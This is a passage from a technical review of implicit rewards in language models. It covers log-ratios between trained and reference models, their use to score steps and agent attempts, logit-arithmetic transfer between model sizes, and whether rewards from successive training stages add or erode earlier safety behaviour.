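A log-ratio also scores every step of a response, which could help find the first mistake in a long solution. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that the usual training makes these step scores unreliable, because it constrains only the total for the whole response, not how that total is divided among the steps. The step scores may then reflect formatting or other features that happen to accompany success.

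Their alternative keeps the log-ratio but changes the training target. At every point in a solution, the method takes the average log-ratio per token so far and trains it to be high if the solution ended correctly and low if it didn't. This requires no labels for individual steps. A correct step in a failed solution gets a low target, but over many solutions the average log-ratio should come to reflect how often solutions that begin the same way succeed.

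The table shows results for Qwen3-0.6B. The first column is F1 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in mathematics solutions. The second is accuracy when the score selects one of several complete solutions.

| Training of the log-ratio | Locating errors | Selecting a solution |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs of solutions | 27.8 | 25.1% |
| Correctness of the whole solution | 25.4 | 26.3% |
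| Correctness, applied at every point | 39.1 | 28.1% |

The new target helped far more with locating errors than with selecting solutions. We would expect this if ordinary training determines a solution's total reward reasonably well but not how that total is divided among the steps. When Gao and colleagues used the scores in reinforcement learning, average accuracy over eight attempts was 16.3% with the new target and 14.0% with DPO. However, the new target's score predicts whether the model that wrote the training solutions would succeed from a given point, and no longer estimates the reward behind a KL-penalised stage.

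### Scoring agents with released models

Oh and colleagues did not train a reward model for their main tests of log-ratios as scores for agents. The reference model for Olmo 3 was its checkpoint before reinforcement learning, and for Gemma 4 and the Qwen models it was the pretrained base model.

In the first test, an agent attempted each task eight times, and the log-ratio was used to select one attempt. The tasks came from four benchmarks covering calling software functions, online shopping, office and banking work, and airline customer service. The table shows the average success rate of the selected attempts.

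| How the attempt was selected | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 33.1% | 54.7% |
| WildReward-8B, trained on conversations with chatbots | 33.1% | 54.8% |
| ThinkPRM-14B, trained on mathematical reasoning | 33.6% | 54.9% |
| Best measure of the agent's own confidence | 31.4% | 55.8% |
| Log-ratio | 38.8% | 62.1% |
| Perfect selection | 45.4% | 67.5% |

Selecting attempts by the log-ratio achieved nearly half of the possible improvement over random selection for Gemma and more than half for Qwen. The gains came mainly from airline service and shopping, where Qwen's success rate rose from 26.4% to 42.0%. On the office and banking tasks, the selected attempts did worse than a single attempt in which the agent always chose its most probable token (43.3% against 48.5% for Gemma, and 91.8% against 94.8% for Qwen).

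The second test was whether the score could predict success from a single attempt. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a successful attempt scores higher than a failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are the results for 50 airline tasks.

| Score | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-14B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | 0.865 | 0.720 | 0.739 | 0.799 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 0.615 | 0.726 | 0.519 | 0.715 |
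| Self-Certainty, a confidence measure | 0.840 | 0.642 | 0.663 | 0.486 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 0.426 | 0.655 | 0.292 | 0.708 |

On 114 retail tasks, the judge scored between 0.85 and 0.90 for three of the four agents, while the log-ratio scored about 0.7. The airline sample is so small that Oh and colleagues don't claim a statistically significant improvement in general. Qwen3-14B completed only six of the 50 tasks, and the 95% interval for its log-ratio score runs from 0.44 to 0.96.

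The third test used the score to find the decisive mistake in each of 184 failed transcripts from teams of agents, by picking the step with the lowest score. On one of the benchmark's two parts, the log-ratio roughly matched AgenTracer, a model trained for this task. A smoothed version, which averages over the most likely tokens at each position, sometimes did better with Gemma.

### The choice of how to combine token scores

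An agent's attempt contains thousands of token scores, which Oh and colleagues had to combine into one number. They combined the token scores within each step, then combined the step scores. Different rules for combining scores can rank the same attempts differently. Suppose one attempt has token scores of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, and another has 1.5 and −0.5. The first has the higher sum and the higher minimum, but the second has the higher average and the higher maximum.

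Oh and colleagues tried 25 ways of combining token scores and reported the best one for each model and benchmark, which they acknowledge is optimistic. The best predictor of success on airline tasks was the highest token score in each step, averaged over steps, while for retail tasks it was the lowest token score in the last step. They suggest that a retail task often depends on one final action, whereas an airline task involves a longer negotiation. The derivation relates total reward to the sum of the log-ratios and gives no reason to use only the highest or lowest token.

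Choosing the best of 25 results can make even a useless score look informative. If the combinations were independent and random, the best would have an expected AUROC of about 0.75 for Qwen3-14B on the airline tasks, slightly above the reported 0.739. For Gemma, which completed 17 tasks, it would be about 0.67, well below the reported 0.865. The real combinations overlap, so the inflation is smaller than this, but it could still explain more of the Qwen3-14B result than of the Gemma result.

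It is fairer to choose the best combination for the other scores too. When Oh and colleagues did this, the average AUROC over eight settings was 0.732 for the log-ratio, 0.695 for the reference model's log-probability and 0.679 for the trained model's log-probability. Comparing the two models therefore adds information, but the reference model alone provides much of the result.

They also fixed one combination for each kind of test. For selecting attempts, the log-ratio's average rank worsened from 1.50 to 2.44 but was still the best of eight methods. For predicting success, it worsened from 1.62 to 3.75, second to the Claude judge and just ahead of ThinkPRM-14B at 4.12. Even these results slightly favour the log-ratio, because they picked the fixed combinations for their average rank on the same benchmarks. The paper also gives two different descriptions of the fixed combination for selecting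 attempts.

### Why the log-ratio does well in one study and badly in another

The studies compared the log-ratio with different alternatives. Razin and colleagues trained the explicit reward model on the same data. In Oh and colleagues' main tests, the competing reward models were trained on mathematics or ordinary conversations, while the log-ratio came from the whole post-training of a modern assistant. Its advantage there may reflect more relevant training rather than a better way of computing a score. AgentPRM, the only reward model trained for one of the benchmarks, selected a successful shopping attempt in 33 of 100 tasks, compared with 35 for the log-ratio.

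The responses were different too. Most of the agents' attempts came from the model that scored them, so they had a similar style and differed mainly in what the agent did, whereas Razin and colleagues used responses from other sources and deliberately changed their wording. As noted earlier, log-ratios are least reliable for responses that the trained model rarely writes. But familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma4-4B's log-ratio predicted the success of attempts by Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B with AUROCs of 0.754 and 0.727, about as well as those models' own log-ratios did.

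A third difference is how far training had pushed the log-ratios. Razin and colleagues used one judgement per pair and trained until the average loss on the chat data was below 0.04. With β = 0.01, a loss that low means the log-odds of chosen against rejected responses had risen by at least 320 nats on average. Because each pair had only one judgement, the size of the log-ratios depends on when training stopped. The experiment is a good test of the log-ratio as a classifier, but not of whether a KL-penalised stage at its optimum reveals its reward.

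**The success with agents doesn't establish that either.** For Gemma and Qwen, the log-ratio mixes the effects of several training stages. For Olmo 3, it covers only reinforcement learning, but that stage had no KL penalty, which the derivation assumes. Olmo 3's AUROC of 0.799 on the airline tasks therefore shows that the score can be useful even when this assumption fails.

### Comparison with the reward used in training

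Oh and colleagues also trained their own agents, with a known reference and reward. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with a version of PPO on two puzzle games: Sokoban, where each move always has the same effect, and FrozenLake, where the intended move succeeds only 80% of the time. For each of 64 new puzzles, they generated 128 attempts and selected one by its log-ratio, averaged over tokens and steps.

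With the true reference, the log-ratio selected a successful attempt on every Sokoban puzzle. With the pretrained Qwen2.5-3B as a substitute, it beat random selection by only 4.1 percentage points. The main tests used the same kind of substitute reference for Gemma and Qwen. A third reference, made by averaging the parameters of the pretrained and final models, recovered about 60% of the gap between the other two.

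On FrozenLake, all three references improved on random selection by similar amounts but remained far below perfect selection. This agrees with the earlier result that the log-ratio leaves out luck, such as a slip after the right move.

A mixed reference can also help when nobody knows the true one. For Qwen3.5-9B on the airline tasks, simple averaging with the pretrained model mostly made predictions worse, but TIES, a more elaborate merging method, improved them over a wide range of mixtures. Oh and colleagues conclude that a reference should be neither too close to the trained model nor too far from it. That may be good practical advice, but it means choosing a reference because it improves predictions, instead of using the one the formula specifies.

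The comparison with the training reward is less favourable on the shopping benchmark. Oh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on this benchmark using GRPO, with a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure, a small penalty for invalid actions and a KL penalty. They then used the log-ratio between the trained model and the Instruct model to select among eight attempts by the Instruct model. The success rate was 38%, compared with 31% for random selection and 45% for perfect selection. If the simulated shop always responds to the same actions in the same way and training had reached its optimum, the sum of the log-ratios would have ranked successes above failures, and selection would have been close to perfect. The log-ratio achieved only half of the possible gain over random selection, although the rule for combining token scores may explain some of the shortfall.

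The Sokoban result is the closest match between the log-ratio and a known training reward, but it tests only whether the highest-scoring attempt succeeds. It doesn't test the stricter prediction described earlier, that attempts at the same puzzle with equal rewards should have equal total log-ratios, because the highest-scoring of 128 attempts can succeed even if that prediction is false.

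## Whether the rewards of different stages add in trained models

The log-ratios of consecutive stages sum to the total by definition, so checking that they do is not evidence of additivity, but two other predictions can be tested. If a stage adds r/β to the log-probabilities of any model it starts from, a log-ratio measured on one pair of models should have the same effect when added to another model's log-probabilities. And if two responses get the same reward in a later stage, that stage should not change the odds between them.

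### Adding one pair's log-ratio to another model

Suppose a small model goes through the helpfulness and safety stages of the running example, and a larger model starts from different probabilities.

| Response | Small model before | Small model after | Ratio | Large model before | Large model, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, helpful and safe | 0.200 | 0.667 | 3.33 | 0.500 | 0.870 |
| B, helpful and harmful | 0.600 | 0.167 | 0.28 | 0.300 | 0.043 |
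| C, refusal | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.83 | 0.200 | 0.087 |

The last column shows the large model's probabilities multiplied by the small pair's ratios and rescaled to sum to 1. Training the large model to the optimum on the same rewards, with the same β, would give the same numbers. Doubling the log-ratios before adding them to the large model's log-probabilities would raise the probability of A to 0.97, as would halving β in both stages.

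The prediction doesn't hold for supervised fine-tuning, because its implied reward depends on the starting model. Suppose demonstrators give A 70% of the time, B 10% and C 20%. Fine-tuning either the small or the large model to the optimum would reproduce those percentages. Adding the small pair's log-ratio to the large model would instead give A 87.5% of the time, B 2.5% and C 10%. This result overshoots because the large model was already closer to the demonstrators.

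A program also can't rescale over all possible responses, so researchers add the log-ratio to the next-token log-probabilities and rescale at every token, which changes the result. If A and B both begin with "Sure" and C is "Sorry", as in the earlier example, this method gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.79, 0.04 and 0.17, about twice as many refusals as the exact calculation. The log-ratio of "Sure" depends on what the small model would probably write next, which was often harmful before training. The large model is more likely to continue safely, so "Sure" should gain more probability there than the small pair's log-ratio gives it.

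*A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) applies this arithmetic to knowledge that a model shouldn't use, such as events after the date of a forecast. It notes that the method can recover the desired model exactly only if that model differs from the original by a linear shift in the logits.

### How much of the gain carries over

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, introduced the method as emulated fine-tuning. They added the log-ratio between a 7-billion-parameter chat model and its base model to a base model with 65 to 180 billion parameters. Across three model families and two sets of 256 prompts, the combination achieved nearly 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy from replacing the small chat model with a large one. GPT-4 counted the factual errors. It agreed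 with human annotators only 61% of the time about whether a response contained an error, though GPT-4 was usually right when they disagreed.

Helpfulness improved less, though the gain was larger when the researchers instead added a large pair's log-ratio to a small base model. In the Llama 2 and Falcon families, adding the large pair's own log-ratio to the large base model would reproduce the large chat model exactly, so any remaining gap comes from a difference between the small and large pairs' log-ratios. Fine-tuning had therefore not added the same reward at both sizes, which isn't surprising, since the chat models had all gone through supervised fine-tuning.

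*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) used the same arithmetic on logits. Adding the log-ratio from Llama 2 7B closed 91% of the gap between the base and chat models at 13B and 88% at 70B, averaged over tests of instruction following, arithmetic, toxicity and truthfulness. These figures are less impressive when compared with how much of the gap the 7B chat model would close by itself.

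*RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is a closer test because its models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. It transferred log-ratios between Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and measured accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. In the table, 0% is the large base model's score and 100% is the large model's score after its own training. The column for the small model alone is calculated from the scores in the two papers.

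| Large model | Source of the log-ratio | Small trained model alone | Large base model plus log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 7B chat | 87% | 91% |
| Llama 2 70B | 7B chat | 76% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7B after reinforcement learning | 69% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 7B after reinforcement learning | 30% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 14B after reinforcement learning | 65% | 85% |

The combination beats the small model in every row, so the log-ratio has a useful effect on a model it wasn't measured on. For Llama 2, however, the small chat model alone achieved most of the reported gain. Some results were also weaker than the averages. On arithmetic problems, the 70B base model scored 9.6%, the combination 32.0% and the real chat model 51.8%, so the log-ratio closed about half of the gap. When Liu and colleagues transferred the effect of training on code, the larger models usually did no better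 than the small code model alone.

Transfer worked better between models of similar size. Ouyang and colleagues also compared the logit differences that reinforcement learning produced in models of different sizes. More of the gain carried over when two sets of differences pointed in more similar directions. If the rewards added exactly, the two sets would be identical, apart from a constant at each position and the effect of future tokens.

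Long written-out reasoning is harder to transfer. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) steered Qwen2.5-32B with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to reason this way on DeepSeek R1's solutions. On six benchmarks, steering closed 45% of the gap to a 32B model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples and 30% of the gap to one fine-tuned on 800,000. When the steered model failed, it sometimes identified contradictions that didn't exist or couldn't recover from a wrong assumption.

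One of their experiments stacks a reinforcement-learning stage on a fine-tuning stage. They took the log-ratio between a 1.5B model before and after reinforcement learning and added it to a 32B model that had only been fine-tuned. The 32B model's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 47.5% on AIME 2024 and from 35.0% to 37.9% on AIME 2025. Reinforcement learning had raised the small model's scores on the same tests by 13.8 and 5.0 points. Each test has only 30 problems, and they had no 32B model with the same reinforcement learning for comparison, so the experiment shows at most that the stage still helped slightly.

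**Search can use the same log-ratios without changing token probabilities.** *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had a large model write several short continuations, kept those with the highest total log-ratio under a pair of small models, and repeated this until the response was complete. This raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 34.4% to 37.9%, although the small models won only about 10% of their own comparisons. Adding log-ratios token by token requires the models to share a vocabulary, so the researchers could test it only on Llama 2 chat models, where it gave little or no improvement.

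The best method depends on the task. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments on writing positive film reviews, adding log-ratios to each token worked better than search, but only when the log-ratios were multiplied by four. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* that log-ratios worked better for adjusting individual tokens, while an explicit value model was better at ranking longer pieces of text. Search only requires the log-ratios to rank text correctly, so its success is weaker evidence that rewards add than a match in probabilities would be.

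### Training on another model's log-ratio

A log-ratio can also serve as the reward for a new training stage. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, took the log-ratio between a 1.5B reasoning model before and after reinforcement learning. They then trained other models to increase it on text that they wrote themselves, with a KL penalty towards each model's starting point. If α is the strength of that penalty, the optimum is

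π\*(y|x) ∝ π_S(y|x) [π_T(y|x)/π_Tref(y|x)]^(1/α)

where π_S is the model before the new stage, and π_T and π_Tref are the small model after and before reinforcement learning. At α = 1, this is the calculation in the first table.

| Model | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | Change in the odds of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, by reinforcement learning | 28.5% | 51.3% | × 2.6 |
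| Qwen3-1.7B, by the log-ratio | 48.3% | 58.3% | × 1.5 |
| R1-Distill-7B, by the log-ratio | 56.7% | 63.1% | × 1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, by the log-ratio | 72.5% | 77.6% | × 1.3 |

Two of the three models were already better than the small model, so they can't have improved just by becoming more like it. Training R1-Distill-7B to directly imitate the small model lowered its score to about 50%. For Qwen3-1.7B, the new method took about four hours on eight processors. The result was comparable to that of an earlier project that ran reinforcement learning on the same model for at least a week on 32 processors.

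The odds improved much less than they had for the small model. These odds are a rough measure because they come from averages over problems of different difficulty. The strength of the transferred reward was also arbitrary, since nobody can recover the small model's β from its two checkpoints. Feng and colleagues therefore adjusted α between 0.5 and 2.5 during training. They also credited each token with only its own log-ratio, not those of later tokens, so their procedure doesn't aim at exactly the optimum above. The results show that the direction of the change carries over, but they can't establish that its size does.

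### Amplifying a stage

If log-ratios add, multiplying one by more than 1 should be like training for longer on the same reward. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes text and learns to match a teacher's probabilities on it. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) derives this as a KL-penalised stage whose reward is the log-ratio between teacher and reference. Giving that reward a weight λ changes the optimum to

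log p\* = λ log q + (1 − λ) log π_ref + a constant

where q is the teacher's distribution over the next token. With λ = 1 the student copies the teacher, and with λ = 2 it moves twice as far from the reference. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) found that a weight above 1 can produce students that outperform their teacher in some cases.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, choose the token with the highest log-ratio between its probability under a DPO model and its probability under the model before DPO. To avoid nonsense, they consider only tokens whose probability under the DPO model is at least a fixed fraction of the most likely token's. They tested one Llama model on prompts from UltraFeedback and scored its responses with a separate reward model. The average score was 0.68 when they always chose the DPO model's most likely token, 1.04 with emulated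 fine-tuning and 2.21 with the new method. The new method had the highest average score in all 24 combinations of model and dataset.

These gains suggest that DPO's log-ratios point towards higher reward and that the DPO model's own probabilities still reflect its reference model. But the amplification weight that works best does not show whether rewards add, because additivity implies that a weight of 1 reproduces the model that direct training would give, not that this model scores highest. Zhang and colleagues got their best results with a weight of 1, whereas Ouyang and colleagues got their highest accuracy on one mathematics benchmark with 0.5.

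### Predicting the result of a combined reward

In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) tested additivity more directly. They trained copies of one model on separate rewards, added their log-ratios with suitable weights, and compared the result with a copy trained on the combined reward. Most of the language experiments used Qwen3-0.6B. One set of models used 20 programmed rewards, such as vocabulary diversity, formality and readability, in combinations of 2 to 16. Other sets used learned reward models, mathematics or tool use.

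When the new reward was a combination of the old ones, adding log-ratios recovered most of the gain from reinforcement learning. The error was often comparable to the difference between two training runs on the same combined reward. In mathematics, one model was trained for correct answers and another for response length. The sum of their log-ratios predicted both accuracy and length well, while neither model alone matched the target on both. So rewards can add closely enough in trained networks to make useful predictions.

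The scale was less predictable. GRPO, which trained one set of the programmed-reward models, makes updates that don't depend on the scale of the reward, so every model moves about equally far. If two models' log-ratios are the same size and uncorrelated, their average is about 71% as large as either one, which makes it smaller than the log-ratio of a model trained on the averaged reward. Hamidieh and colleagues corrected for this with an additional multiplier.

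They also found that the log-ratios of the 20 models varied along only about half as many effective directions as the rewards. At exact optima with the same β, each log-ratio would equal its reward divided by β, apart from a constant for each prompt, so the log-ratios and rewards would have the same number of directions. Training on different rewards must therefore have changed the models in partly similar ways. This overlap helps the method predict the effect of new rewards that aren't combinations of the old ones, but it also means that a log-ratio reflects more than the reward its model was trained on.

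Each of these models was trained directly from the same reference model. Testing whether a stage has the same effect before and after another stage requires experiments that train models on the stages in sequence.

### Whether later training leaves earlier preferences alone

In the running example, the safety stage gives A and C the same reward, so it preserves the four-to-one odds that the helpfulness stage created. Real training sequences don't always behave this way. In Lou and colleagues' test with four special tokens, for example, the model trained by sequential DPO never produced all four.

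Theory suggests that reinforcement learning should preserve many earlier preferences. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses a simplified model that first chooses a reasoning strategy and then carries it out. As the KL penalty approaches zero, training eliminates some strategies and leaves the others in their original proportions. Suppose a model uses three strategies 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If training eliminates the most common one, the others rise to 60% and 40%, still in a ratio of three to two.

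The same analysis explains how training on one task can affect another. If the strategies share features across tasks, eliminating the first strategy on the training prompts also eliminates it on other tasks. The share of attempts using a valid strategy would then double from 30% to 60% on a task where only the second strategy works, and fall from 50% to zero on a task where only the first works.

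#### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning usually changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues fed 50 mathematics solutions from a reinforcement-trained 32B model into base models, one token at a time. At more than 95% of positions, the base model's most likely next token was the one the trained model had chosen. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning on mathematics produced a much larger KL divergence than reinforcement learning, even on non-reasoning tasks. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that fine-tuning and distillation changed far more token positions than reinforcement learning did.

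These measurements don't show that reinforcement learning preserves the odds between responses. A token can remain the most likely even if its probability changes a lot, and small changes at many positions add up over a long response.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained models on new tasks, including mathematics, science questions and tool use, and measured forgetting by testing the models on unrelated abilities. For the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. The best predictor of forgetting was how far the trained model's distribution had moved from the original model's on prompts from the new task. In a small artificial problem where the researchers could calculate the correct solution closest to the original model, supervised fine-tuning towards that solution caused less forgetting than reinforcement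 learning.

The running example shows why two ways of learning the same task can move a model by such different amounts. Suppose the new task is never to refuse. Of the policies that never refuse, the closest to the original model gives A 25% of the time and B 75%, at a KL divergence of 0.22 nats from the original. Training only on demonstrations of A would also eliminate refusals, but the divergence would be 1.61 nats. Reinforcement learning tends to find nearby solutions because it samples from the current model, while demonstrations may come from any source.

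This supports the idea that a KL-penalised stage preserves more than supervised fine-tuning does. But it conflicts with exact additivity, because the forgetting occurred on prompts from other tasks. If a model could adjust its responses to each prompt independently, training on mathematics wouldn't change its answers to anything else.

#### Combining fine-tuning and preference tuning

As explained earlier, the order of supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning matters even at the exact optimum. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, by Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), concludes that training in sequence gives a worse trade-off between the two objectives than optimising both losses together, because the model gradually forgets the first stage during the second. Their joint methods did better with similar compute.

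When objectives are trained jointly, no last stage can overwrite the others, but the result no longer divides into one log-ratio per stage. An investigator would have to infer each objective's contribution from the training data and weights instead of from checkpoints.

Benchmarks on open pipelines show changes between stages but don't explain them. For example, Olmo 3's score on the instruction-following test IFEval fell slightly after preference tuning. This stage may have favoured responses that followed instructions less well, or it may have changed this behaviour by accident. Researchers can use the published checkpoints to compare the log-ratios of otherwise similar responses that do and don't follow an instruction.

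#### The return towards pretrained behaviour

Several groups have found that further training can weaken a model's safety behaviour, sometimes even when the new data seem harmless. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji and colleagues (2024) argue that models have a general tendency, which they call elasticity, to return to their pretrained distribution. They explain it by comparing training with data compression. They argue that when new training disturbs a model, performance on each earlier dataset deteriorates roughly in inverse proportion to the dataset's size, so alignment suffers most because alignment data are a tiny share of the total.

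Their experiments support parts of this account. Moving a fine-tuned model back towards an earlier checkpoint was easier than moving the earlier checkpoint forward. When later training opposed a desired behaviour, models trained on more examples of it also lost it faster at first, and then more slowly. Both the initial drop and the later slowing were stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

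The additive formula has no term that pulls a model back towards π_0. Once developers reset the reference, the result of a new stage depends only on that stage's reward and the probabilities of the model it starts from. Two models with identical probabilities should therefore respond identically to the next stage, however they were trained. Elasticity would contradict this prediction if two such models responded differently because of their histories.

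Ji and colleagues' comparisons don't isolate that effect, because the models with more alignment training also started from different probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning makes larger initial changes to a model's logits when the model's outputs differ more from the new data, which could explain part of the rapid early decline. The dependence on pretraining data and model size is harder to explain this way, and suggests that the network's parameters return to some behaviours more easily than to others.

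### Separating the explanations

When a model loses an earlier behaviour, the cause may be an effect that additivity predicts, a factor that the assumptions behind additivity don't cover, or a failure of those assumptions.

| Explanation | What happens | Relation to additivity |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal stage weights | the later reward favours the opposite behaviour, and r/β is larger than in the earlier stage | predicted |
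| A supervised stage | training replaces the current distribution with that of the demonstrations | outside it, because the implied reward depends on the starting model |
| Narrow prompt coverage | one of the stages had no examples of the prompts where the behaviour is tested | predicts that a stage has no effect on prompts it didn't cover |
| Shared parameters | training on some prompts changes responses to others, or links responses that the reward treats separately | contradicts it |
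| Unfinished optimisation | the stage stops before its log-ratios match its reward | contradicts the prediction about rewards, though the log-ratios still add |

Narrow coverage and shared parameters usually act together. If safety training covers only some kinds of dangerous request, any safe behaviour on the others comes from generalisation through shared parameters. Later training unrelated to safety can weaken that generalisation by changing those parameters. A KL penalty helps only on the prompts where developers apply it.

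Suppose safe answers become less common after a stage meant only to improve mathematics. A developer can compute that stage's log-ratios for safe and harmful answers to the same requests. If the log-ratios are equal, the stage preserved the odds between the two, and the loss must come from a shift to a third kind of response, such as a refusal. If the harmful answers have higher log-ratios, the developer can check whether the training reward also scored them higher. If it did, the change is what additivity predicts, and the developer can correct the reward or its weight.

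If the reward scored them equally, the developer can add the safety prompts to the mathematics stage, with a KL penalty towards the model from before that stage, and continue training. If the difference then shrinks towards zero, it was probably due to unfinished optimisation or missing prompts. If it remains after long training, the network probably can't learn the mathematics task fully without also changing its answers to the safety prompts.
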